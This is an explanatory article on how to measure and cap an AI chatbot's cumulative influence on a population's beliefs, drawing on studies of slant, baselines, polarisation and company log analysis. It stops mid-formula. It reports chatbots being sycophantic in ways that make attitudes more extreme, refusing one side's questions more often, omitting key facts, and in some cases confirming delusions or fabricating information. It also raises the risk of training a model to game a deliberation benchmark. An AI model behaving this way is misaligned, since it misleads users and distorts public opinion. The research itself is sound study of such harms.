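# Measuring and Capping an AI System's Cumulative Influence on What a Population Believes

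## Why influence is counted across conversations

An AI system's cumulative influence is the total difference it makes to what people believe or favour, across all of its users and conversations in a stated period. People ask these systems, mostly chatbots that run on large language models, about subjects such as tax policy, vaccines and wars, and an answer can leave a reader slightly more or less convinced of something. One such change is usually too small to matter. The case for measuring the total is that a few systems hold a very large number of these conversations.

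OpenAI's ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. The number of distinct people may well be lower, because someone who has several accounts or deletes browser cookies can be counted more than once. A 2025 usage study by OpenAI and academic researchers acknowledged this, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. In October 2026, the chief executive of Google's parent company said that Google's Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, as reported in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is a monthly figure, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly one. The two figures also can't simply be added, because some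 people use both apps.

### Terms and units

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) quotes a psychological definition of belief as the acceptance of something as true, real or valid. It also describes a philosophical account in which belief comes in degrees, and a person counts as believing a claim once their confidence is high enough to act on. Surveys draw on the second account when they ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something. "A higher minimum wage reduces employment" expresses a belief, and opposition to a higher minimum wage is an attitude. The two often change together, but a person can accept the claim about employment and still want the higher wage.

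Influence is always a change from a baseline, meaning whatever the person would have used or thought otherwise. They might have used no AI at all, a search engine, or last year's model. Influence doesn't have to be intentional. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a paper on writing with AI assistance, cites earlier research in which people who wrote with suggestions from a biased assistant produced text that reflected the assistant's opinions. The paper treats this as a form of influence, although the assistant only suggested the next few words and never argued for anything.

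Persuasion is narrower than influence, covering only communication that aims to change someone's mind, by good arguments or bad ones. Manipulation is narrower still, and definitions of it depend on the means used. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its chatbot Claude to behave, defines manipulation as an attempt to influence people through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. *SHAPE* (2023), a framework for judging the ethics of influence, lists the usual grounds for objecting to it: secrecy about intent or method, harm, loss of agency, invasion of privacy, and service to outside interests at the person's expense. It mostly does not draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable influence. Total influence can be measured without drawing that line or deciding whether the influence is welcome. A chatbot that gives a worried parent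 accurate evidence on vaccine safety may influence the parent a good deal without manipulating anyone, and the change still belongs in the total.

Researchers report changes in belief in scale points, standard deviations (SDs) or percentage points, and the same change can look quite different in each. Suppose people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, and their answers form a bell-shaped curve with an average of 50 and an SD of 25. The SD describes how widely answers vary between people; here about two thirds of them fall between 25 and 75. If everyone's support rises by 1 point on the scale, the change is only 0.04 SD, which seems tiny. But it lifts the share of people above the midpoint from 50% to about 51.6%, a rise of 1.6 percentage points, which could decide a close referendum. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 40% to 42% is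 2 percentage points, or 5 percent of the original figure. The SD is useful for comparing studies that used different scales, but its size depends on how divided the sample was to begin with.

### How small shifts cancel or add up

Suppose an AI system discusses that policy with a million different people and shifts each person's support by 1 point. If the shifts are independent and equally likely to go up or down, most of the movement cancels. The average of N such shifts is typically about 1/√N points, so average support moves by about 0.001 points. If all the shifts go the same way, average support moves by the full 1 point, a thousand times as far, even though each conversation moves one person by the same amount in both cases.

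The shift in a reader's belief in conversation *i* can be written as *b* + *eᵢ*, where *b* is a consistent slant common to all the conversations and *eᵢ* is the effect of whatever was peculiar to that one, such as the wording of the question, the reader's mood, or an example that happened to be persuasive. Averaged over N people, the peculiar parts shrink towards σ/√N, where σ is their typical size, while the slant stays the same. Suppose σ is 1 point and *b* is only 0.05 points. In any one conversation the slant is a twentieth of the noise, and no reader of the transcript could find it. Averaged over 400 conversations, the two are equal. Over a million, the slant is fifty times the remaining noise.

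When a million people talk the policy over with different friends and colleagues, they hear different mistakes, and these partly cancel. They don't cancel fully because friends read the same newspapers and share the prejudices of their town or trade, so human conversation has its own *b*. Newspapers and broadcasters had one long before chatbots existed, and the nearest older parallel to a chatbot is a television channel with a national audience. The channel's slant is public because critics can watch the same programme as everyone else, whereas chatbot answers reach people one at a time and in private.

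The number of systems matters as well as the number of users. If the million people are spread evenly over 1,000 chatbots, each with its own slant of 1 point in a random direction, average support typically moves by about 0.03 points. With three chatbots, it typically moves by 0.58 points. The real market looks closer to the three-chatbot case. Guingrich and colleagues observe that most users deal with ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and argue that an update to one of these models could therefore shift beliefs in one direction across a whole population. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure such a shift. It also does not depend on whether the companies' slants agree. If they do agree, even the modest cancellation between three systems disappears, and there are reasons to expect some agreement. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of epistemic "monocultures",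 in which AI systems come to favour the same ways of gathering information, framing problems and weighing evidence. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists the homogenisation of beliefs among seven threats to governance.

A chatbot's slant can also depend on who is asking. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users makes supporters of a policy more supportive and opponents more opposed. The two groups may move apart while average support stays the same, so the sum of a million signed shifts would miss most of the change in opinion.

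### Why checks on single conversations miss it

Companies commonly examine a chatbot's answers one at a time, looking for falsehood, deception or help with something dangerous. An answer can shift its reader by 1 point without any of these, for example by putting one side's case first and describing it in slightly more detail, with every sentence accurate. Even if a filter could measure the change in belief directly and blocked any conversation that moved someone by more than 5 points, all million conversations would pass, and average support would still move by 1 point. A limit of *t* points per conversation guarantees only that the average moves by no more than *t* for each conversation a person has. To hold the average to a tenth of a point this way, the filter would have to detect shifts of a tenth of a point in individuals, whose answers to the same survey question vary by more than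 that from one day to the next.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Roughly 0.51% concerned elections or voting, 0.01% included a user asking whom or what to vote for, and 0.002% broke the company's rules on election integrity. In a million such conversations, a check for violations would catch about 20, and a check for requests for voting advice about 100. Some 57,500 would touch on political or social questions, and a slant, if Claude had one, could affect users in any of them. Anthropic also measures political bias in Claude's answers, which is a much more direct test for slant than checking for misuse, but how far those answers change readers' beliefs has to be measured separately.

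### The parts of the total

An estimate of cumulative influence has four parts:

exposure × effect per conversation × persistence + spillover

Exposure is how many people receive answers on an issue, how often, and with what slant. The effect per conversation is the average change in belief that one conversation causes. Persistence is the share of that change that remains after a given time. Spillover is the change in belief among people who never used the system but picked up the new view from someone who did.

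To see how the parts combine, suppose that 2 million of a country's 10 million adults each have one conversation with a chatbot about a proposed tax during one month. The chatbot's answers lean in favour of the tax, and each conversation raises support by 1 point on average. At the end of the month, 40% of that change remains. Multiplying the first three parts gives 800,000 person-points, where a person-point is a shift of 1 point in one person. If those users then talk to family and colleagues and shift them by a further 200,000 person-points, the total is 1 million, and average support across the country has risen by 0.1 points.

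The first three parts are multiplied together, so an error in any of them changes the first term by the same proportion. If persistence were 10% instead of 40%, the first term would fall from 800,000 to 200,000. Multiplying averages is also accurate only when the parts do not vary together. People who ask a chatbot about a tax may still be undecided, and if they are easier to persuade than the volunteers in an experiment, the product will be too low. If they have already read widely and are harder to persuade, it will be too high.

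There is older research on each part. Media effects research, which studies how news, television and advertising affect their audiences, provides methods for measuring exposure and how quickly an effect fades. Mathematical models of opinion change provide the spillover term by specifying how far people move towards the views of those they talk to. Work on impact penalties, which lower an AI system's reward in training when it changes something it should leave alone, suggests how to train a system to keep its total influence small once someone has set a maximum, called an influence budget.

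### Who has raised the concern

The broadest statement comes from *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a review by thirty authors, several of whom run persuasion experiments. It defines epistemic risks as risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep a healthy information environment, and traces them to three mechanisms. The first is persuasion and manipulation, which includes unintended harm from sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree. The second is cognitive offloading, where people let AI do their thinking for them. The third is feedback loops, in which people and AI systems draw on each other's output and the range of ideas narrows. Yang and colleagues expect the three to amplify one another. They also think AI could improve collective reasoning to an unprecedented degree, though not by default, so the cumulative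 effect could in principle be good or bad.

In *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, a position paper calling for early intervention, He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information. They argue that model development contains mechanisms of hidden influence that society then amplifies. If they are right, a slant may enter during development without anyone choosing it, and an inquiry into a company's intentions would not find it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that no single deployment of AI fundamentally undermines shared knowledge, but that the collective effect progressively destabilises it. This claim concerns the direction of the effect, and researchers still dispute its size.

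Anthropic addresses this concern in Claude's constitution, the document that guides its training. The January 2026 text says that Claude talks with a large number of people at once, so nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society" compared with one individual doing the same. It asks Claude to be mindful of this influence and to favour approaches that help people weigh evidence for themselves, and it names dependence on AI and the homogenisation of views as outcomes to avoid. Anthropic does not conclude that Claude should keep its views to itself or stop calling false things false. A later passage, on requests that might be harmful, suggests imagining the same message arriving from 1,000 different users, because Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". The same reasoning applies to slant, since a habit of phrasing is also a policy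 that affects everyone who asks.

Anthropic's web page for *Claude's Constitution* calls the document the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, and says that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect it. The document's passage on society-wide influence gives no numerical threshold for how far average opinion on an issue would have to move, or over what period, before the effect counted as too large. An outside auditor therefore could not use it to judge whether a measured total shift in opinion was acceptable.

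## Deciding which changes in belief to count

A limit such as "no more than 1 point a year" means little until someone specifies whose beliefs and which beliefs to count, the period, the baseline, and the summary number. Depending on these choices, the same conversations can give a large total or zero.

### Population, beliefs and period

The population can be a system's users or everyone in the country. In the tax example above, the 2 million users had moved by 0.4 points on average at the end of the month, and the 10 million adults by 0.1 points. Both figures are correct, so a company that wants its system to seem less influential can report the smaller one.

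A real survey found the same gap. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about current affairs or political issues in the previous four weeks, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. When the researchers asked people to pick their sources of political information from a list, only 9% chose chatbots.

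The beliefs have to be chosen before the results are known, because a company that chooses afterwards can pick those on which its system had no effect. They also have to include more than views on policy, because a survey limited to those would miss effects such as a change in people's trust in AI. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked with chatbots that had a political group identity, some of which took a stance that didn't fit their group. Conversations with those chatbots left people with less trust in AI than conversations with a chatbot from their own side that agreed with them.

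Shifts on different issues can also cancel out when averaged. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues. Across all 20, the ordinary answers of Grok, xAI's chatbot, won almost equal average approval from liberals and conservatives, with a difference of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But liberals approved of them more than conservatives did on abortion and affirmative action, and less on deportation and taxing the wealthy. These ratings measure approval rather than changes in belief, but a total of belief changes would have the same problem, so it's safer to report each issue separately.

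The measurement period needs a start date, an end date and a record of which versions of the system ran between them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports on 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, in which the simulated user revealed a political identity before asking a question. On abortion, Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberal and conservative users, while the later Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. A single annual figure covering both versions would not accurately describe either one. The end date matters because only part of a change in belief may persist.

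### The baseline

To measure a system's influence, a researcher compares people who used it with similar people who used an alternative, and subtracts the second group's average change in belief from the first's. Suppose support for a tax rises by 3 points among people who have a conversation with a chatbot, by 2.5 points among people who spend half an hour with a search engine, and by 0.5 points among people who look nothing up, because of the news. The chatbot's influence is then 2.5 points compared with no research and 0.5 points compared with search.

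Search is the obvious comparison for a chatbot because many people are switching from search engines to chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, points out that a search engine returns a list of different sources, while a chatbot returns a single fluent answer. The worry is that voters who switch will end up with a narrower or less reliable picture.

Luettgau and colleagues tested this with randomised trials on a further 2,858 people in the UK. In the main trial, 1,147 participants rated their agreement with 16 statements, eight true and eight false, on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements covered climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or to internet search, and asked them to research two of the four topics. Everyone then rated the statements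 again. Each person's other two topics served as a second baseline.

Researching a topic raised belief in the true statements relative to the false ones by an estimated 0.26 in the units of the researchers' statistical model (95% interval from 0.19 to 0.32). Using a chatbot added an estimated 0.02 (interval from −0.09 to 0.13). So people learned about as much with a chatbot as without one, and those with chatbots took 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the others.

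The trial doesn't establish that the two methods are equivalent. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible, but their interval extends beyond that range in both directions. The data are still consistent with a chatbot advantage half as large as the effect of doing research.

The same participants also rated progressive and conservative statements on the four topics, and here the conclusion depends on the baseline. Researching a topic moved people towards the progressive statements and away from the conservative ones by 0.23 in the model's units, about equally whether they used a chatbot or search. Chatbots therefore moved opinion in a progressive direction compared with topics that people did not research, but made no detectable difference compared with search. An auditor could accurately report either result. The comparison with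 search is relevant to what happens when voters switch from search engines to chatbots, but it can't show whether the two share a slant.

A baseline can also go out of date. Luettgau and colleagues note that most search engines now show AI-written summaries, so a search group today would be using AI as well, and any influence common to both would vanish in the subtraction. Using last year's model as the baseline is worse in this respect. If each new model moves support for the tax 1 point further than its predecessor did, five annual reports can each show an influence of 1 point while the total reaches 5. A fixed baseline avoids this, although people who use no AI at all are becoming harder to find and less typical of everyone else. (Designers of impact penalties have to choose a baseline too, for use inside training.)

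Claims about polarisation also depend on the baseline. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, giving it away and supporting public policies. Participants first reported which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary AI model, chatted with a version told to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann defined polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

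The ordinary model was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, but it still narrowed the gap by 0.22 SD compared with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic version left a wider gap than the ordinary one, but not a detectably wider gap than no chat (p = 0.34). Added sycophancy therefore counts as polarising only if the baseline is an ordinary chatbot rather than no chatbot.

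A study that only compares people before and after a conversation has no baseline from people who did not have the conversation. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), participants wrote political arguments with or without an AI partner. The researchers predicted that the AI partner would generally reduce hostility between party supporters, but the data did not support this when they compared the pooled AI groups with people who did the task without AI.

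### The summary number

Let *yᵢ* be what person *i* believes after using the system, and *bᵢ* what the same person would have believed under the baseline. Four summary numbers are in common use:

- The mean shift is the average of *yᵢ* − *bᵢ*, with its sign.
- The average absolute shift is the average of |*yᵢ* − *bᵢ*|, which ignores direction.
- The change in spread is the SD of the *y* values minus the SD of the *b* values.
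- The loss of diversity is the fall in the number of different views that people hold.

In this example, four people rate their support for the tax at 40, 45, 55 and 60 under the baseline, and a chatbot might affect them in four ways.

| | Support after use | Mean shift | Average absolute shift | SD | Different views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40, 45, 55, 60 | – | – | 7.9 | 4 |
| Chatbot favours the tax | 50, 55, 65, 70 | +10 | 10 | 7.9 | 4 |
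| Chatbot agrees with everyone | 30, 35, 65, 70 | 0 | 10 | 17.7 | 4 |
| Chatbot gives everyone the same middle view | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Chatbot sorts people into two camps | 40, 40, 60, 60 | 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 2 |

The chatbot that agrees with everyone moves each person by 10 points, and the gap between the two supporters and the two opponents grows from 15 points to 35. The mean shift is zero, so a company that reported only the mean could accurately say that its chatbot had no net effect on opinion about the tax.

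The average absolute shift does register the change, but it is also 10 for the chatbot that favours the tax, so, unlike the SD, it doesn't distinguish a slant from polarisation. In the two-camps case the SD rises while the number of different views falls, so spread and diversity need separate measures. In *Measures of Polarization and Diversity* (2013), Bramson, Grim and colleagues treat polarisation and diversity as two ways of describing one distribution of attitudes. In a longer paper, *Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures* (2016), they separate nine senses of polarisation, including the distance between the two most extreme people, the average distance from the mean, and the share of possible answers that at least one person holds. They call this last one a crude measure of diversity, and show that each measure can change while another stays the same.

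The average absolute shift is also the hardest of the four to measure. It requires *bᵢ* for each person, and nobody can observe what one individual would have believed otherwise. A randomised trial gives the mean and spread of each group, but not each person's *bᵢ*. Researchers often substitute the change from before to after, which adds noise because people answer the same question slightly differently each time. Suppose the difference between someone's two answers on a 0-to-10 scale varies randomly around zero with an SD of 1. The average absolute change is then 0.8 even if the chatbot has no influence. If the chatbot moves everyone up by 0.5, the figure rises only to about 0.9. Subtracting the control group's 0.8 leaves 0.1, a fifth of the true shift.

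Diversity is easier to track in what people write than in their answers to surveys, which offer only a few options. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports a sustained loss of conceptual diversity in people's messages to chatbots after the release of new GPT versions, based on a collection of real conversations called WildChat. The paper interprets this as evidence of a feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs and reinforce them. However, because it compares messages from different dates, a change in who was using the service, or what for, could have produced some of the drop. People can also send more similar messages without holding more similar beliefs.

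For a population total, the mean shift on each issue is the most useful main figure, because it shows how far average opinion moved and a trial can measure it. Researchers should report the change in spread alongside it. If they recorded people's views beforehand, they should also report the mean shift separately for those who started on each side. In the example of the chatbot that agrees with everyone, these shifts would be −10 and +10, an effect that the overall mean can hide.

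### Comparing AI influence with deliberation

None of the four numbers distinguishes between informing someone and misleading them. This causes no trouble while the total is only a measurement, but once it is capped, a chatbot can stay under the cap by teaching people less.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to tell good influence from bad without first agreeing on the right answer to each political question. Its standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them vetted and balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree, and then survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who change their minds this way mostly do so for reasons they recognise and endorse. If chatbots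 move people in the same direction, that is some evidence that their influence is acceptable too.

The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and how AI chatbots should behave. They then recruited 4,088 people in the US and assigned each of them one topic and one of six widely used models, made by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest, a control group, chatted with it about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after.

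About 44% of those who discussed their topic reported that the chatbot had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the US politics questions and 1.30 points on the AI questions. These are absolute changes from before to after, so they include the noise described above.

In the main test, proposals that gained support after deliberation also tended to gain support after people talked to a chatbot, both for US politics (p = 0.02) and for AI policy (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), which suggests that discussing the topic was responsible, rather than answering the questions twice or using a chatbot. The low p-values indicate that the association is unlikely to be chance, but not how closely the two sets of changes match. Hewitt and colleagues think that noise in both sets makes the match look weaker than it is.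 The six models had similar effects, with no significant differences overall.

The spread of people's ratings, measured by standard deviation, fell by 0.13 in the deliberative polls but rose after the chatbot discussions, by 0.11 on US politics and 0.10 on AI policy. The rise from before to after was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07), so some of the widening may have come from answering the same questions twice. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls and hardly changed after the chatbot discussions (+0.03, p = 0.71). It's fairly clear, then, that the chatbot discussions didn't bring people's views closer together as deliberation had, but the evidence that they pushed views further apart is weaker.

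Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one explanation but say their analysis doesn't confirm it. Conlon and Schwardmann's result counts somewhat against it, because their sycophantic model brought people closer together. But most of their tasks were personal or financial decisions, where a useful fact can pull everyone towards the same choice, and policy questions may not work that way. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard models in that research had no effect on political attitudes.

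Hewitt and colleagues warn against using their benchmark as a training target. They call it a procedural standard, meaning one that concerns how people change their minds, but it compares only the direction in which a chatbot and a deliberative poll move average opinion. The two can move opinion in the same direction by very different means. A developer who trained a model to score well would be teaching it to push users towards the conclusions of four past polls, and flattery or misleading claims would earn the same score as good explanations.

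Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing material, and no one can do that from a completely neutral position. All the data are American. Polls also go out of date, which is partly why the researchers left out immigration. A chatbot might inform people better than a deliberative poll did and lead them to the opposite conclusion, so they recommend investigating large differences case by case instead of automatically counting them against the model.

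### Other standards for acceptable influence

One alternative is to count only the influence of false claims. Fact-checkers can check claims, and Luettgau and colleagues' use of true and false statements shows that researchers can measure the effect on belief. But true statements can also mislead. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a theoretical argument and experimental evidence that when an AI system chooses information to fit what the user already suspects, the user becomes more confident without getting any closer to the truth. In the three experiments on sycophantic chatbots, too, one-sided presentation of facts accounted for the increase in extremity. Many political questions also have no true answer to check. Stray and colleagues contrast "do you favor carbon taxes?" with the factual question "is climate change occurring?"

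Another standard is respect for the person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines rational persuasion as influence that succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, and manipulation as the deliberate subversion of honesty, transparency and autonomy. Most people would accept this distinction in clear cases, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to apply it in practice. The distinction also suits cumulative influence poorly, because a slant that nobody intended would not count as manipulation however many people it moved. One could test for respect without knowing anyone's intentions by later showing people the best arguments that the chatbot left out and measuring how much of the change in belief remains, but each issue would need a separate experiment.

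Influence can also be judged differently depending on whether we consider its effect on each person or on society. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies hidden influence in conversations with AI, points out that steering someone away from a considered personal choice may be good for the population and still paternalistic towards that person. Influence can also be good for the person but bad for the population. An influence budget for a population would not protect individuals from such paternalism, so each person would need a separate budget.

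Stray and colleagues propose political balance. They call an answer balanced if both sides approve of it equally and no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. In their study, an answer with one short paragraph for each side came closest to this on 60% of the issues. It scored 0.68 with conservatives and 0.69 with liberals, while an answer written entirely for one side scored about 0.75 with that side. The ordinary answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama scored higher with liberals than with conservatives, and the gap was widest for GPT, at 0.72 against 0.60.

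So balance lowers approval of a chatbot's answers only slightly on average, though the effect varies. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion when the answer included the other side. Some participants objected to what they saw as false balance, including one who wrote that school vouchers had only one side. People can also approve of an answer that changes their mind, which is a larger problem for measurement. One participant liked Gemini's answer on the minimum wage and wrote, "I didn't think of it that way before." A balanced answer may still shift average opinion if one side's arguments are less familiar to most readers.

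The remaining option is to count every change. Nobody then has to judge whether a change was good, which helps an outside auditor whom companies and political parties will both accuse of bias. But a limit on all changes protects existing beliefs whether or not they are true. It therefore makes sense to use different standards for measuring influence and limiting it. An auditor can measure all influence and publish the total, along with how much of it moved people towards accurate beliefs. The limit can then apply only to questions of value, where there is no agreed correct answer. Questions of fact and value can't be fully separated, since Luettgau and colleagues' participants changed their political views while looking up facts. Even so, this approach at least stops the limit from penalising a chatbot for correcting a plain error.

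### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, because a moderate view is also a political position, and that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. They add that nobody can fully verify neutrality, since the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. If they are right, a system with zero measured influence isn't neutral, because it leaves opinion where newspapers, schools and earlier technology had put it, and some people benefit from that.

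Influence can still be measured despite this objection, because the baseline has to be stated but doesn't have to be neutral. The Celsius scale starts at the freezing point of water, which doesn't imply that freezing is the right temperature for a room. The objection does apply to a limit on influence, because keeping opinion close to a baseline favors that baseline. The people who set the limit should therefore defend their choice of baseline openly and publish results against more than one, so that others can see how much the results depend on that choice.

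Fisher and colleagues argue that developers can still approximate neutrality, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree". They describe eight ways to do so, which can conflict. For example, a system with what they call uniform neutrality gives everyone the same answer, while one with reflective neutrality mirrors each user's own leaning. The mirroring system treats every user alike in one sense, but it is also the chatbot in the table that agrees with everyone and more than doubles the spread of opinion. Unless a developer specifies which kind of neutrality they are promising, they could mean either.

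Fisher and colleagues give two reasons why refusing to discuss politics doesn't avoid the problem. A refusal can keep people from learning what their rights are, and a system that refuses one side more often than the other is biased even if each refusal is polite and neutral. Timoneda found uneven refusals. On abortion, Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never with other users, although it did not simply agree with the conservatives. Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. A test that scores only the answers a system gives would leave out most of this behavior. Timoneda counts an answer that takes no side as a refusal, so some of these refusals may have been informative.

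Leaving things out can have a similar effect and is harder to spot. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found what they call hard censorship (outright refusals) and soft censorship (answers that omitted or played down key facts). Both were mostly suited to the audience in the developer's home country.

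Neither audit measured how refusals and omissions affect people's beliefs, and this effect also depends on the baseline. Suppose a search engine would have raised someone's support for the tax by 2 points. If a chatbot refuses to discuss the tax and the person gives up, the chatbot's influence is −2 points compared with using search and zero compared with doing no research. If the person uses the search engine instead, the influence compared with search is zero. Researchers could find out whether people more often give up or switch to search by giving one randomly chosen group a chatbot that declines the topic and recording what those people read and believe afterwards.

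## Measuring how many people hear what

An exposure table records, for each issue, how many people received answers in a stated period, how many conversations each of them had, and the slant of the answers. One way to score slant is to subtract the share of answers that favour one side from the share that favour the other, which gives a number between −1 and +1.

The table below covers one month in the invented country of 10 million adults, where 2 million people asked a chatbot about a proposed tax. A much smaller group asked repeatedly about a plan to close rural hospitals.

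| Issue | Who asked | People | Conversations each | Slant | Net slanted conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed tax | Supporters | 800,000 | 1 | +0.3 | +240,000 |
| Proposed tax | Opponents | 800,000 | 1 | −0.1 | −80,000 |
| Proposed tax | Undecided | 400,000 | 1 | +0.1 | +40,000 |
| Closing rural hospitals | Everyone who asked | 100,000 | 4 | −0.5 | −200,000 |

The last column is the product of the three before it. The total is +200,000 for the tax and −200,000 for the hospitals, although only a twentieth as many people asked about the hospitals. Four conversations may not move someone four times as far as one, so the table should keep people and frequency in separate columns. The tax needs three rows because this chatbot answers supporters and opponents differently, which a single row with the average slant, +0.1, would hide.

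No single source provides all the data needed. Company logs are best for identifying what people ask about, but they are less useful for counting the distinct people asking, and measuring slant usually requires a separate test.

### Company logs

AI companies hold the fullest record of what their systems tell people, but the conversations are private and far too numerous for staff to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to address this, in which a language model processes the conversations and staff see only summaries of large groups. The model first answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Software groups similar answers together, and a model writes a title and short description for each group. Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already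 knew, and it recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a company could afford to run it every month.

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights and has begun running it for outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote their own questions. Anthropic ran each group's questions on about 250,000 conversations and shared only the descriptions and counts. An auditor could use the same arrangement to find out which side of an issue each answer favoured. The question would need a "no slant" option, because Anthropic warns that a model required to find a problem in every conversation will find one.

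The closest thing so far to an exposure study of beliefs is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used Clio to analyze 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Among other things, the researchers looked for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form distorted beliefs. In severe cases, Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. A classifier found severe cases in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. They also found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a distorted belief. They regard this as a lower bound, since people rarely come back to report what they did next.

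OpenAI's main usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), also relied on automated classifiers. According to OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages were requests for information or advice, 40% were requests for ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% were neither. OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data release, and *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026.

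These figures can't fill an exposure table. The documentation for the first version of OpenAI's data lists seven broad topics, none of them political, and a factual question about the tax would probably fall into the same "seeking information" category as recipes. The data also don't measure slant. Adding a category for the tax wouldn't help much at the current sample size, which is 100,000 messages a month according to the documentation. If one message in 1,000 concerned the tax, each month's sample would contain about 100 such messages.

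*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified 4.3 million conversations from three public collections. Politics came up in 3.3% of conversations in WildChat, which offered free access to ChatGPT in return for the data, in 3.9% of those from a site for comparing models, and in 18.7% of those that users had chosen to share publicly. The gap shows that the rate depends heavily on who contributes, and Zu warns against treating any of these figures as the rate for all AI users.

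The measurement also depends on what counts as political. Zu counted dealings with government, such as help with official forms. Elections made up only 4.8% of the political conversations in WildChat, so an exposure table that covered only elections would leave out most of the conversations in which a political slant could matter. Across the three collections, 64.7% of political messages sought information or an explanation, and 9.4% stated or argued for an opinion.

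### Correcting for classifier errors

Even an accurate classifier can badly miscount something rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations steers the user's beliefs, and a classifier correctly flags 99% of those conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the others (its specificity). In a million conversations, it flags 990 of the 1,000 that steer beliefs, but also 9,990 of the 999,000 that don't. Only about 9% of its 10,980 flags are right, and the raw count is about eleven times the true number.

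If the classifier's error rates are known, a formula removes the excess:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

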